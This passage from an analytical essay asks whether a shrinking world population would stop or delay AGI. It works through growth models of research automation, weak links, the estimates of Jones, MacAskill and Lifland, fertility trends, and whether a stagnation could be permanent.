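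In the faster case, five of the 7.5 years would come in the first 29 years after the build-up, and the other 2.5 over the whole remaining future. If the build-up ended in 2032, those 29 years would run to about 2061, a few years after the earliest forecast for the population peak and more than twenty years before the United Nations' date. If AGI were within reach of the second stage, it would therefore probably arrive before the number of researchers had fallen very far.

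The end of the build-up would also hold back AI research more than the population decline that followed. Keeping research constant for a thousand years, instead of letting it shrink, would add only the equivalent of about two to four years of build-up. A growing population would make a much larger difference if it kept the economy growing for three centuries. Population decline therefore decides whether AGI gets built only if AGI needs more than about 7.5 further years of build-up (or 13, if effort doubles every two years) and people in a growing world would have been willing to continue the research long enough to supply them. If AGI needs less, it can be built even as the population shrinks.

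These estimates assume that AI progress depends on the total amount of AI research, as Hanson assumes for innovation in general. They leave out machines that do the research themselves, which could restart growth in research effort at any point. They also leave out unexpected breakthroughs. Todd thinks new ways to improve AI have appeared every year or two, and fundamental advances, such as deep learning, roughly once a decade. But he links both to rising computing power and research talent, so both should also become less frequent after the build-up.

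AI also depends on other fields. Deep learning combined ideas from the 1970s and 1980s with the faster computers that chip researchers later built, and keeping up Moore's law takes more and more of those researchers. If they became scarce, computing power would stop getting cheaper, which would affect AI developers even if they kept all their own staff.

Shrinking markets would also raise the cost per user. A developer pays to train a model once and, like any software company, spreads the cost over all its users. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 213*, Hanson predicts that a shrinking world will struggle to pay the fixed costs of its software and will make do with less variety. For AI, this effect should be small at first. A 10-billion-dollar training run costs ten dollars per user with a billion users and twenty dollars with half a billion, which people would readily pay for a useful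 system. The effect would matter for runs that cost trillions.

Hanson also told Rutt that once innovation has fallen to a tenth of its peak, progress that used to take a decade takes a century. If the population halves every 60 years, research effort would fall to a tenth of its peak in about two hundred years. He expects governments to lose interest in research during this decline, because they support it partly out of fear that rival countries will overtake them, and that fear fades when nobody is innovating much. AI's share of the economy could then start to fall as well, and the second stage would deliver less than the table suggests.

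## AI as a replacement for missing researchers

AI could do some of the work of missing researchers without being AGI. If it did enough, technology would keep improving while the population shrank, and AGI might still arrive later. Adding machines to the idea production function gives a rough estimate of how much is enough, which depends on how many goods machines produce as well as how much research they do.

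### Putting machines into the equation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2018), treats AI as a form of automation in which machines take over one task after another from people, in both production and research. The calculation below applies this approach to a shrinking population, with numbers that do not come from the paper.

Let machines do a share a of research tasks and a share b of production tasks, while people do the rest. Research effort R and output Y are then

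R = K^a × N^(1−a)

Y = A^σ × K^b × N^(1−b)

where K is the stock of machines. In the idea production function, R replaces the number of people:

growth of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose the economy keeps its machines in proportion to its output, so that K is a fixed multiple of Y. Substituting this into the output equation and solving for Y gives

Y = constant × N × A^(σ/(1−b))

Machines per person therefore increase with technology, in proportion to A^(σ/(1−b)). Since R equals N × (K/N)^a, research effort is proportional to N × A^(σa/(1−b)), and the idea production function becomes

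growth of A = constant × N^λ × A^θ, where θ = λσa/(1−b) − β

The exponent θ (theta) combines two opposing effects. Better technology makes the next idea harder to find, which gives the −β. It also makes the economy richer, so it can build more machines to do research. The division by 1 − b appears because machines help to make more machines. This doubles the effect of better technology on the machine stock if machines do half of production, and quadruples it if they do three quarters. If machines do no research, a is zero, θ equals −β, and Jones's original ceiling applies again.

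### How much automation is enough

With the population shrinking at rate η, the N^λ term falls by λη a year. The A^θ term grows at θ times the growth rate of technology, which starts at g. Progress never stops if

θ × g ≥ λη

because machines then add at least as much research as the missing people take away. If θ × g is smaller, growth slows, keeps slowing, and technology approaches

ceiling = A0 × (1 − θg/(λη))^(−1/θ)

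This is the old formula with −θ in place of β. When θ is zero, the ceiling is A0 × exp(g/(λη)).

The table uses λ = σ = 1, β = 3 and a rate of 1 percent for both initial growth and population decline. It assumes that machines do the same share of research as of production. The table gives technology as a multiple of today's level.

| Share of tasks machines do | θ | Technology after 100 years | Technology in the long run |
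|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| One half | −2 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Three quarters | 0 | 1.88 | 2.72 |
| Four fifths | 1 | 2.72 | grows 1 percent a year for ever |

Automating half of all work barely raises the ceiling on technology, but increasing the automated share from three quarters to four fifths removes it. If machines do nine tenths of the work, technology in the equation becomes infinite after 18 years, so the equation is no longer realistic by then.

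Income grows more than technology because people also have more machines to work with. With three quarters of tasks automated, income per person ends about 55 times higher than today, while technology ends less than three times higher. A world with a shrinking population could therefore become very rich and still stop making new discoveries.

The threshold is fairly robust. If σ is 1, the condition for endless progress simplifies to

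a/(1−b) ≥ β/λ + η/g

and λ matters only through its ratio to β. The American data put that ratio at about three, so the threshold stays at 80 percent whatever λ is. With a ratio of two, closer to Aschenbrenner's estimate, it falls to 75 percent, and with a ratio of five it rises to 86 percent. Halving the rate of population decline lowers it only to 78 percent, and doubling the rate raises it to 83 percent.

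The next table gives the long-run level of technology when research and production are automated to different degrees, with the other values unchanged.

| Share of research that machines do | Machines do a third of production | Half of production | Three quarters of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.69 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.76 | 1.84 | 2.72 |
| All | 1.84 | 2.00 | grows 1 percent a year for ever |

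In this model, even AI that did all the research couldn't keep discovery going forever in an otherwise ordinary economy. If machines did only a third of production, there would still be a ceiling of 1.84, because the economy would need people to make the research machines and would make fewer of them as its population shrank. Production includes farming, building and nursing, so automating three quarters of it would take capable robots as well as software.

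### What the calculation assumes

Several of these assumptions are open to question, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction.

The calculation assumes that research uses a fixed share of the economy's machines. A rising share would increase research effort, as AI developers' growing budgets do now, but only temporarily. The calculation also assumes that research machines increase in number but not in quality. If their quality improved at the same rate as technology in general, the threshold would fall from 80 to about 76 percent. AI systems have improved much faster than that, so the calculation probably underestimates what they could do.

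Correcting the measured value of β has the opposite effect and raises the threshold. Bloom and colleagues count researchers but not the growing stock of equipment each one uses, so their β of about 3 is too low. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts labour's share of American research spending at around 70 percent, which leaves about 30 percent for machines and other inputs. With the correction, β rises to about 3.5 and the threshold to 82 percent.

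Today's economy is far below either figure. Machines and other capital earned 42 percent of income in American private business in 2023, up from 35 percent in 1950. At that pace, the share would take about four hundred years to reach 80 percent. A sudden break from this trend could make that time much shorter, and much of the debate among economists is about whether AI will cause one.

The most important assumption is that enough machines can make up for any shortage of people, because the equations multiply the two together.

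### Weak links

In many kinds of work, that isn't true. In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, leaked in the cold, and excellent engines could not compensate for a bad seal. Kremer, who compared the isolated regions, built a model of economic development partly inspired by this accident. Economists now call the tasks that hold back everything else weak links.

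Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea of weak links to research. Computers invert matrices (a standard step in scientific calculation) almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

The historical record partly supports Jones. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1870s. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, quotes him on the electric light, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. Many such inventions automated part of the work of finding ideas, but none changed the long-run growth rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100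 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

The strength of a weak link depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At 1, as in the equations above, enough of one task can always replace another. Below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of costs and the elasticity is ε (epsilon), output rises by a factor of

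(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so at an elasticity of one half, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by just 18 percent. Citing Jones's article, Conversable Economist reports a 19 percent gain from replacing half of all inputs. That figure matches the formula at a lower elasticity of 0.2.

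The same formula can describe research when the population is shrinking. If machines do some tasks perfectly and without limit while people must always do the rest, research effort jumps once, by the factor in the formula, and then shrinks with the population. Technology still reaches a ceiling, though a higher one than it would without the machines. The table gives that ceiling as a multiple of today's technology, again with β = 3, λ = 1 and both rates at 1 percent. This calculation extends Jones and Tonetti's formula and is not their own result.

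| Share of research that machines do perfectly | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1.9 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| 95 percent | 2.3 | 3.9 | 29 |
| 99 percent | 2.8 | 6.7 | 144 |

AI short of AGI, by definition, leaves some research tasks to people. If those tasks are essential, such AI cannot remove the ceiling, but it could raise it a long way, and the population argument holds only if AGI lies above the raised ceiling. Moving from AI that does 80 percent of research to AI that does 99 percent raises the ceiling slightly if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, but enormously if it is 0.75.

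Jones and Tonetti's evidence on past automation also shows why a count of tasks can mislead. They had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By this count, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In the multiplying equations, capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that machines do, so capital would now earn about 81 percent of income, but it earns 42 percent. Tasks become cheap after machines take them over, so their share of costs shrinks and more of the money goes to work that people still do. A chatbot's judgement of 1950s factories is weak evidence for exact numbers, but the gap between 81 and 42 is too wide for modest errors to explain.

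In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if machines keep improving at the pace they have in private business. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. In the slower simulation, the economy looks the same for about 75 years whether or not such tasks remain. Economic data this century might therefore not show whether these tasks will eventually impose a ceiling.

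All of these simulations assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year. In the slower one, long-run growth is proportional to population growth, so it would not last if the population were shrinking. In the faster one, growth explodes even with a constant population. Jones and Tonetti expect reality to lie between the two.

Other economists dispute that weak links rule out explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises work by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. This agrees with Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. The dispute is mostly about how fast the number of tasks that need humans shrinks and whether it ever reaches zero.

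### If AI matched human researchers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what would happen once that list was nearly empty. They start from the point at which AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that research requires, which they call parity and consider likely by 2045.

They estimate that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grew by about 4 percent. In their conservative case, developers can no longer enlarge their training runs by the time AI reaches parity with human researchers, and improvements in efficiency and computing power also slow. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for ten years, about ten-million-fold in all. When they put this into the idea production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology ends the decade at about 50 times its starting level,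 an advance that would take more than three hundred years at the usual 1.25 percent a year. A century's worth of progress in a decade would need only a 600-fold increase in research effort.

At such rates, the birth rate hardly matters. One fivefold increase offsets 160 years of population decline at 1 percent a year.

These numbers are projections from assumed growth rates, and they concern AI that is already close to AGI, so they aren't evidence that lesser AI would keep discovery going. But they suggest that if AI reached parity with human researchers before the number of researchers had fallen far, a shortage of people would soon stop mattering.

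MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments will hold AI researchers back. But they argue that fields such as mathematics and computer science need few experiments, that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the most useful ones, and that simulations could replace others. In a footnote, they account for this limit by assigning a 70 percent share of research to thinking and 30 percent to equipment and physical work. Thinking then has to grow about 43 percent faster to produce the same progress, which is a small obstacle compared with a fivefold annual increase.

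That footnote multiplies thinking and physical work together, as the first model in this section does, so it assumes an elasticity of 1. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, unlimited thinking with no extra laboratories would increase research effort by a factor of only 1.7. For a 600-fold increase, the elasticity would have to be about 0.84 or higher. More laboratories would help, and robots might eventually build them, but the increase depends heavily on the elasticity for research, which neither pair has measured.

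Another of their footnotes concedes that if extra AI researchers first take the work that can be done in parallel, progress comes to depend on experiments that must be run in sequence. Under an equation suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, even a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises growth to only about 20 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear. But growth of 20 percent a year would still far exceed the loss from a shrinking population.

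AI could also speed up research on AI itself, creating a feedback loop. The loop can sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that performance generally more than doubles, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. Like the chip figures, these estimates compare research effort with the performance of one product, so they are weak evidence of how hard discovery is in other fields.

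### Could too much automation slow discovery?

So far, more automation has always meant more discovery, but Bazzichi and colleagues describe a model in which it sometimes leads to less because of how companies compete. In this model, a company makes a discovery by combining existing ideas. Combining distant ideas is harder but produces a bigger advance, and the company earns a monopoly profit until a rival overtakes it.

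AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, which encourages companies to attempt more ambitious research. It also helps their rivals, which shortens each monopoly. Major discoveries open up more follow-up work and attract more rivals. Past some level of automation, companies start to prefer smaller advances that invite less competition.

With the model's main parameter values, companies become less ambitious once machines do about 80 percent of research tasks. Knowledge still grows faster and faster, because the small advances come so often. With alternative values that assume larger gains from distant ideas and weaker crowding among researchers, ambition peaks at about 25 percent automation, and automation beyond about 70 percent slows the growth of knowledge.

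The slowdown appears only in the alternative case, and growth stays positive there. The model holds the labour force constant and doesn't make ideas harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so it contains neither of the forces behind the Empty Planet result. The 70 and 80 percent figures are unrelated to the 80 percent threshold calculated earlier. Longer patents might fix the slowdown, since it comes from short monopolies, and Bazzichi and colleagues say their simulations suggest this. A government short of researchers would have good reason to lengthen patents.

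### What AI contributes to research now

The companies that build AI publish the most striking measurements of what it adds to research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervise this work.

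OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. More than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). This fits Jones's example of the matrix, in which the machine does the calculation and a person decides which calculation is worth doing.

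Both claims are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind its percentage. The companies have commercial reasons to look advanced, though they know more about their own work than outsiders do.

Even if Anthropic's 26 percent is exactly right, it isn't the *a* in the equations, because it covers only one company in one field. If AI did 26 percent of the work of the 320,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States, India and Germany, and none of the work in any other field, it would do about 1 percent of the world's research. Including China's AI researchers probably wouldn't make that share large.

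The percentage also measures something different from the variable a in the equations, which is the share of research effort that grows when the economy adds machines without adding people. Work that Claude leads under supervision still takes a supervisor's time, so if supervision is essential, the number of supervisors limits how much of this work can happen. AI probably also starts with the tasks that suit it best, so going from 0 to 26 percent may be easier than going from 70 to 96.

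If we generously assume that machines do 26 percent of all research everywhere and 42 percent of production, and that nothing else changes, the multiplying equations put the ceiling at 1.64 times today's technology, compared with 1.59 without machines. The speed of the change is more impressive than its level. Claude's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, while a population shrinking by 1 percent a year loses half a percent of its people in that time.

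Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Weak links would easily explain this. At an elasticity of 0.3, even perfect and unlimited automation of 26 percent of research would speed it up by only about 14 percent. A doubling would require an elasticity of about 0.7. The finding is equally consistent with AI that leads many tasks without yet doing them much faster or better than people, so it isn't enough to determine the elasticity.

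Evidence from outside the AI companies also shows large gains on particular tasks and smaller ones overall. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 found that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but the range of topics studied has narrowed by 4.6 percent. Scientists who were already productive may have been quicker to take up AI, so the threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect. The number of papers is also only a rough measure of discoveries, particularly when AI makes papers easier to write.

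AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example of what AI far short of AGI can do. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to millions of years of researchers' work. Medicine has not advanced by nearly that much, because finding a protein's shape is only one step towards a drug. Bazzichi and colleagues cite work by Hill and Stein which found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after AlphaFold2 appeared, so AI doesn't always draw scientists towards familiar subjects. In drug development, other studies they review found that AI has helped most with moderately novel drugs and in companies with enough expertise to recognise its mistakes. A shrinking population would have fewer of these experts.

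### Ageing as a spur to automation

The falling birth rate may speed up automation. When workers become scarce, wages rise relative to the cost of machines, and employers have more reason to automate. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that the countries with the most old people per working-age person also have the most industrial robots per worker (reported in Yango, 2026, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*).

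This matters for the population argument because, in the model above, progress continues for ever only if machines do most of production, even when they already do all of the research. Ageing encourages the automation of production, most strongly in countries that are running out of workers. However, old countries also tend to be rich and industrial, so this pattern alone doesn't show how much of their automation is due to age. Capital's share of American income rose by seven percentage points over 73 years, while the country was ageing.

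Ageing also affects the cost of machines. In Yango's model, households choose how much to save and how many children to have, and companies invest in AI separately from ordinary capital. When people expect to live longer, they save more for retirement. The extra savings lower interest rates, which makes it cheaper to build anything expensive, including data centres. Improvements in AI raise interest rates, because companies compete for money to invest in it. An ageing world that is building a lot of AI therefore has extra savings to meet the demand for investment.

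In Yango's model, longer lives reduce fertility because people work and save more and have less time for children. Better AI raises fertility slightly by raising wages, which makes households richer. If AI replaces workers easily enough to lower wages, it reduces fertility instead, though Yango considers this unlikely given standard estimates.

His model covers the response to a single improvement in AI, and the extra output fades over time, so it can't show whether automation would continue for centuries. Yango cites an estimate by Anton Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while the quality-adjusted output of AI grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. The price of AI's services is therefore falling very quickly. If AI substitutes well for the work that people still do, that fall in price makes up for a great many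 missing researchers. If it doesn't, AI's services will become almost free and a small part of the total cost, as happened with other tasks that machines took over, and research will go only as fast as the remaining people can do their part.

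## Whether the stagnation would be permanent

If AI short of AGI can't make up for the missing researchers, discovery slows to almost nothing, but AGI could still come later. A stagnation of three hundred years delays AGI by about three hundred years. Only one that never ends, or that ends in extinction, prevents AGI.

### Estimates of the length

MacAskill thinks a stagnation could last for centuries or even millennia. In an example from his book, which Lifland quotes, there is a 90 percent chance that the stagnation lasts a couple of centuries and a 10 percent chance that it lasts ten thousand years. Its expected length is then 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years, and the ten-thousand-year case accounts for 1,000 of them.

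Lifland put the expected length at 600 years and gave less than 2 percent to a stagnation of ten thousand years or more. A 2 percent chance of ten thousand years would contribute 200 of those 600 years, leaving an average of about 400 years for the other cases. Outside the extreme case, he therefore expects a longer stagnation than MacAskill does. They disagree mainly about the chance of the extreme case, which is at least five times as high in MacAskill's example.

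A 10 percent chance that stagnation lasts ten thousand years is a strong claim. If the chance that some society restarts discovery is the same every century, and stagnations last two hundred years on average, that chance is about 40 percent a century. The probability of a hundred centuries without a restart is then practically zero. To reach 10 percent, one has to believe that the world could enter a condition in which a restart is very unlikely in any century. MacAskill suggests a uniform world culture, a shrunken population and repeated catastrophes as possible causes.

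### One culture everywhere

A stagnation would end if just one country restarted technological progress. If the world contains many different societies that keep changing, one of them will probably succeed. MacAskill worries that much of the world already shares a culture, which could turn against science or stop rewarding it. Modern secular life has already absorbed some religious groups that used to have many children. A world government opposed to new technology could make the problem worse.

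Lifland replies that the world's cultures still differ considerably, and that they have grown more alike as technology has become more powerful. A stagnating world would have weaker tools for imposing uniformity. The world would also have to stay uniform for thousands of years, which he thinks is less than 5 percent likely. His reply is persuasive on the ten-thousand-year case, since people have only farmed for about twelve thousand years and no government or religion has lasted anywhere near ten thousand. It is much less persuasive against the possibility of a uniform culture that lasts three or four centuries.

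Lifland thinks repeated catastrophes are the most plausible cause of a very long stagnation. But in that case wars or plagues would be holding the world back, and a low birth rate would matter mainly because it would leave fewer people to rebuild.

### Too few people to start again

MacAskill also points out that an inventive society in a world with fewer people would have to achieve more on its own. Hanson expects innovation to recover only once the economy has regrown to its old size, and writes on Overcoming Bias that recovery would take even longer if the habit of innovating had died out.

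In Jones's model, by contrast, discovery speeds up as soon as the population starts to grow, but regaining the old population would not restore the old pace. With β = 3 and λ = 1, a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year ends up with technology about 1.6 times today's, which makes ideas four times as hard to find. The original number of people would then produce growth of 0.25 percent a year instead of 1 percent.

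Discovery can continue even if the population never grows again. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) compares futures in which fertility stays low with futures in which it returns to replacement. A return to replacement stops the decline but does not restore the earlier population. At 1.66 children per woman, the population shrinks by about 0.8 percent a year, so each century of delay more than halves the size at which it settles.

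If the population settled at a fifth of its peak, or about two billion people, technological progress would be delayed for a very long time but would not stop permanently. With β = 3, λ = 1 and initial growth of 1 percent, technology would take about 870 years from the start of the decline to double, compared with about 230 years if the population had never shrunk.

A much smaller population might do no research, as in Romer's model, but nobody knows how small it would have to be. Europe and the United States together had fewer than 200 million people in 1800 and made steady progress, although ideas were easier to find then.

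### The trap in Jones's model

Governments that wait to raise birth rates until the costs of a shrinking population are obvious may wait too long. Jones found that after a long enough delay, even an ideal planner would choose not to raise them.

The planner is an imaginary government that maximises the welfare of a typical family and its descendants. It counts the benefit of children's ideas to everyone else, which the parents in the model ignore, so it wants more births than parents choose. How many more depends on what an extra person's ideas are worth.

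Their worth depends on what Jones loosely calls knowledge per person, A^β / N^λ, which measures technology relative to population. When this ratio is high, the stock of ideas is large and hard to improve, and few people are working on it. Each year's discoveries then add almost nothing to income, so one more person's share of them is worth little.

While the population shrinks, knowledge per person keeps rising, because technology still improves slowly as the number of people falls. This reduces the planner's gain from extra births, so the gain is smaller the longer a society waits. If it waits too long, the planner still wants more children than parents do, but too few to bring knowledge per person down. The gain from extra births then keeps falling until the planner accepts the same shrinking population that parents would have chosen without a policy.

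Jones illustrates this with a population that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, λ = 3/4 and β = 2. If the planner takes over while productivity still grows by 1 percent a year, or even 0.25 percent, the population eventually settles into permanent growth of 1.16 percent a year and income per person into permanent growth of 0.43 percent. Once productivity growth has slowed to about 0.1 percent, it is too late for the planner to prevent permanent stagnation. The planner's population begins to shrink when productivity growth is around 0.06 percent a year, and income rises only another 31 percent after that.

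He gives the threshold as a growth rate, but his equations also imply when it would be reached. If productivity growth starts at 1 percent a year, it takes about 240 years to fall to 0.1 percent, and by then 30 percent of the original population remains. Governments would therefore have more than two centuries to act.

People in the trap could still have more children, but they would judge that the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Adults in the growing future spend 46 percent of their time raising children, compared with an eighth in the shrinking one. The result also depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value somewhat faster than Jones assumes in his main case, the planner never chooses the growing future, no matter how early they take over.

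The argument for a trap is least convincing for AGI, because Jones's planner expects each discovery to bring a smaller improvement than the last. A planner who thought that two more centuries of research might produce AGI would value extra researchers far more, and might still choose to raise births after productivity growth had fallen below 0.1 percent. Also, religious communities that want large families do not base that choice on the value of research.

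### Losing what people already know

Jones notes that historians have documented fundamental ideas being lost when civilisations declined. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would fall in a world with a shrinking population.

In his equation, if people forget 0.1 percent of technology a year, progress turns negative once discovery adds less than 0.1 percent a year. In the example above, that happens after roughly 240 years, about when the trap closes. The rate of decline would then approach 0.1 percent a year, which would halve technology about every 700 years.

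The evidence that small populations lose knowledge comes mostly from Tasmania and Flinders Island, the two smallest regions in Kremer's comparison. He took both as a possible sign that knowledge decays. Some archaeologists think Tasmania had too few people left to pass on difficult skills, while others think the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth making in their environment. On Flinders Island, nobody can separate the effects of lost knowledge from those of hunger, disease or bad luck.

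Neither island is much like a shrinking modern world. Tasmanians had to remember their techniques, whereas a world of two billion people would have libraries and computers. Jones similarly says that our methods of storing knowledge may remain effective.

Written records do not preserve everything, though. Advanced chip factories depend on thousands of specialists whose skills no manual fully describes, and if the last factory closed, restarting production could take decades. Hanson expects a shrinking economy to keep repairing its complex systems at rising cost or to abandon them. AI probably depends on such systems more than most technologies do.

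Even so, lost knowledge would lengthen a stagnation but not make it permanent. In Jones's equation, a lower level of technology makes the next idea easier to find. People who know that something once worked also have a better start than its first inventors did.

### Groups that keep having children

Much of the case for recovery rests on minorities who still have many children. If a small group has four children per woman while everyone else has 1.5, and the group's children do the same, the group makes up a growing share of each generation and average fertility eventually rises.

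Children of large families tend to have large families themselves. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) adds this effect to the United Nations method, assuming that inheritance explains about 30 percent of the differences in fertility between people. According to Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, world fertility in this projection starts to rise around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman in 2100, compared with 1.82 without inheritance.

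That lift of 0.39 takes fertility back above replacement only because they assume fertility will soon stop falling, at a level not far below 2.1. On Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's path, fertility falls to about 1.36, so the same lift would raise it to 1.75, and the population would still shrink.

How strongly children follow their parents in family size is disputed. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, report that the association is substantial and has grown over time. The economist Tom Vogl finds that as fertility nears replacement, the growing weight of large families works against the decline. But by his estimate, quoted by Geruso and Spears, differences between families raise average fertility by about 4 percent where it is below three, which would lift 1.5 children per woman to 1.56.

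A national average says little about a closed community such as the Amish, in which far more children may follow their parents. For such a group, what matters is how many children each woman has and what share of them stay. If replacement is 2.1 and those who leave adopt the majority's habits, the group grows only if

children per woman × share who stay > 2.1

The table shows roughly how many years a group of one million people would need to reach one billion, assuming 30-year generations. It is an illustration, not a projection for any real group.

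| Children per woman | 90 percent stay | 75 percent stay | 50 percent stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 220 | 270 | 580 |
| 4 | 380 | 580 | never |
| 3 | 820 | 3,000 | never |
| 2.5 | 3,000 | never | never |

Good figures on how many children stay in high-fertility religious groups are scarce. A reader of Overcoming Bias recalled, without giving a source, that more than 90 percent of Amish children now remain Amish and that the share has been rising. Another reader objected that many people raised in conservative religious groups leave as adults. Jones cites work showing that ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. At that rate, the group would grow even if two thirds of its children left.

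Such rates may not last. Geruso and Spears followed sixteen groups in India, divided by education, religion and region, and found that fertility fell in every group and that the gap between groups narrowed. They write that high fertility used to mean six children per woman and now means 2.5. They also question how a small community could keep its discipline once it had hundreds of millions of members. They cite simulations by Warren in which a high-fertility group takes around seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

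Hanson expects these groups to repopulate the world eventually, but he is suspicious of the idea that selection will reverse the decline now, because it did not do so in ancient Greece or Rome. But on the same blog, he cites the growth of Christianity in the Roman Empire as an example of a fertile minority taking over. A reader replied that Christianity may have grown mostly by conversion. The Roman case doesn't settle the question, because no one has reliable figures for Christian birth rates.

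AGI requires research as well as population growth. A community that retains its children by keeping them away from universities won't do much research, but if it sends them there, it may lose its high birth rate. A recovery through such groups would probably need a later generation to accept university education, and fertility might then fall again. The world could go through several long cycles of growth and decline, but each cycle would add some research, so this too would only delay AGI.

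### Paying people to have children

Governments already try to raise birth rates, with poor results. Geruso and Spears examined 27 countries with good records in which women born in some year since 1950 averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives. The average has not risen back above two in any of them. It is 1.4 in Japan and 1.8 in Canada.

Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, explain why policies to raise fertility can appear to work. A cash bonus may persuade a couple to have at 28 the child they had planned for 31. This raises that year's births and fertility rate, but the couple has no more children than they would have had anyway. Geruso and Spears find that such policies can change the annual figures a lot while hardly changing how many children women have over their lives. More women now have no children, and mothers have fewer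 children, so a successful policy would probably have to change both.

Demographers led by Wolfgang Lutz, whom Geruso and Spears cite, have warned of a "low fertility trap" in which workplaces, housing and people's wishes adapt to small families, making it harder for birth rates to rise again. Unlike the trap in Jones's model, this one could take hold within a generation or two.

Hanson thinks large enough payments per child would raise birth rates and that governments could finance them with debt. He doubts that elites would accept the harm to things they value, such as long schooling, late marriage and gender equality. He also claims that nearly all past societies whose birth rates fell this low failed to recover.

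A more hopeful argument, which a reader of Overcoming Bias attributes to Gøsta Esping-Andersen and Francesco Billari, is that politicians will eventually adopt policies strong enough to raise birth rates because voters want them. In surveys across almost all rich countries, people say they would like more than 2.1 children on average, but no policy has worked so far.

Twenty-seven failures out of 27 is strong evidence about the next few decades but much weaker evidence about the next few centuries. The countries share many customs and pressures, so they are not 27 independent tests, and none has yet seen its population fall by half. Geruso and Spears themselves cite a projection by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives world fertility a 90 percent chance of staying below replacement until 2300, which leaves a 10 percent chance that it will not.

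### Cloning and genetic enhancement

Lifland thinks technologies other than AI, such as human cloning and genetic enhancement, could also end a stagnation. He considers both feasible already or close to it, and thinks countries avoid them mainly because of taboos. If stagnation looked likely, he expects at least some countries would try them, because any that succeeded could become a world power.

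These methods might produce more exceptional scientists from a smaller population. At 1.48 children per woman, each generation is about 70 percent as large as the one before, so each generation of researchers would have to be about 40 percent more productive than the last to keep research effort constant. Jones objects that schooling raises ability only once. That objection might apply less to genetic selection, which parents could repeat in every generation, though nobody knows how large the gains could be.

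A more basic limit of cloning is that someone still has to carry and raise the child. Geruso and Spears mention artificial wombs and robot nannies as possible answers but doubt that anyone should count on them within three hundred years. All of these technologies would take research to perfect, so a world that waited until it had few scientists might be unable to develop them. Lifland's prediction that some country would break the taboo is a guess, but only one country would have to do so, and people would have centuries to change their minds.

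### What "never" would require

Low birth rates cannot by themselves cause a stagnation of ten thousand years. At 1.66 children per woman, a population of ten billion would fall below one person after about 2,900 years. At the United Nations' higher figure of 1.86, this would take about 5,700 years. Long before then, humanity would either die out or return to replacement fertility, after which a stable population could resume slow progress.

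Permanent stagnation would therefore require something besides low fertility, such as a worldwide culture that rejected research forever or a stable population too small to support research. The chance of a restart would also have to fall to zero and stay there, because even a small, steady chance each century makes a restart almost certain eventually, unless extinction comes first.

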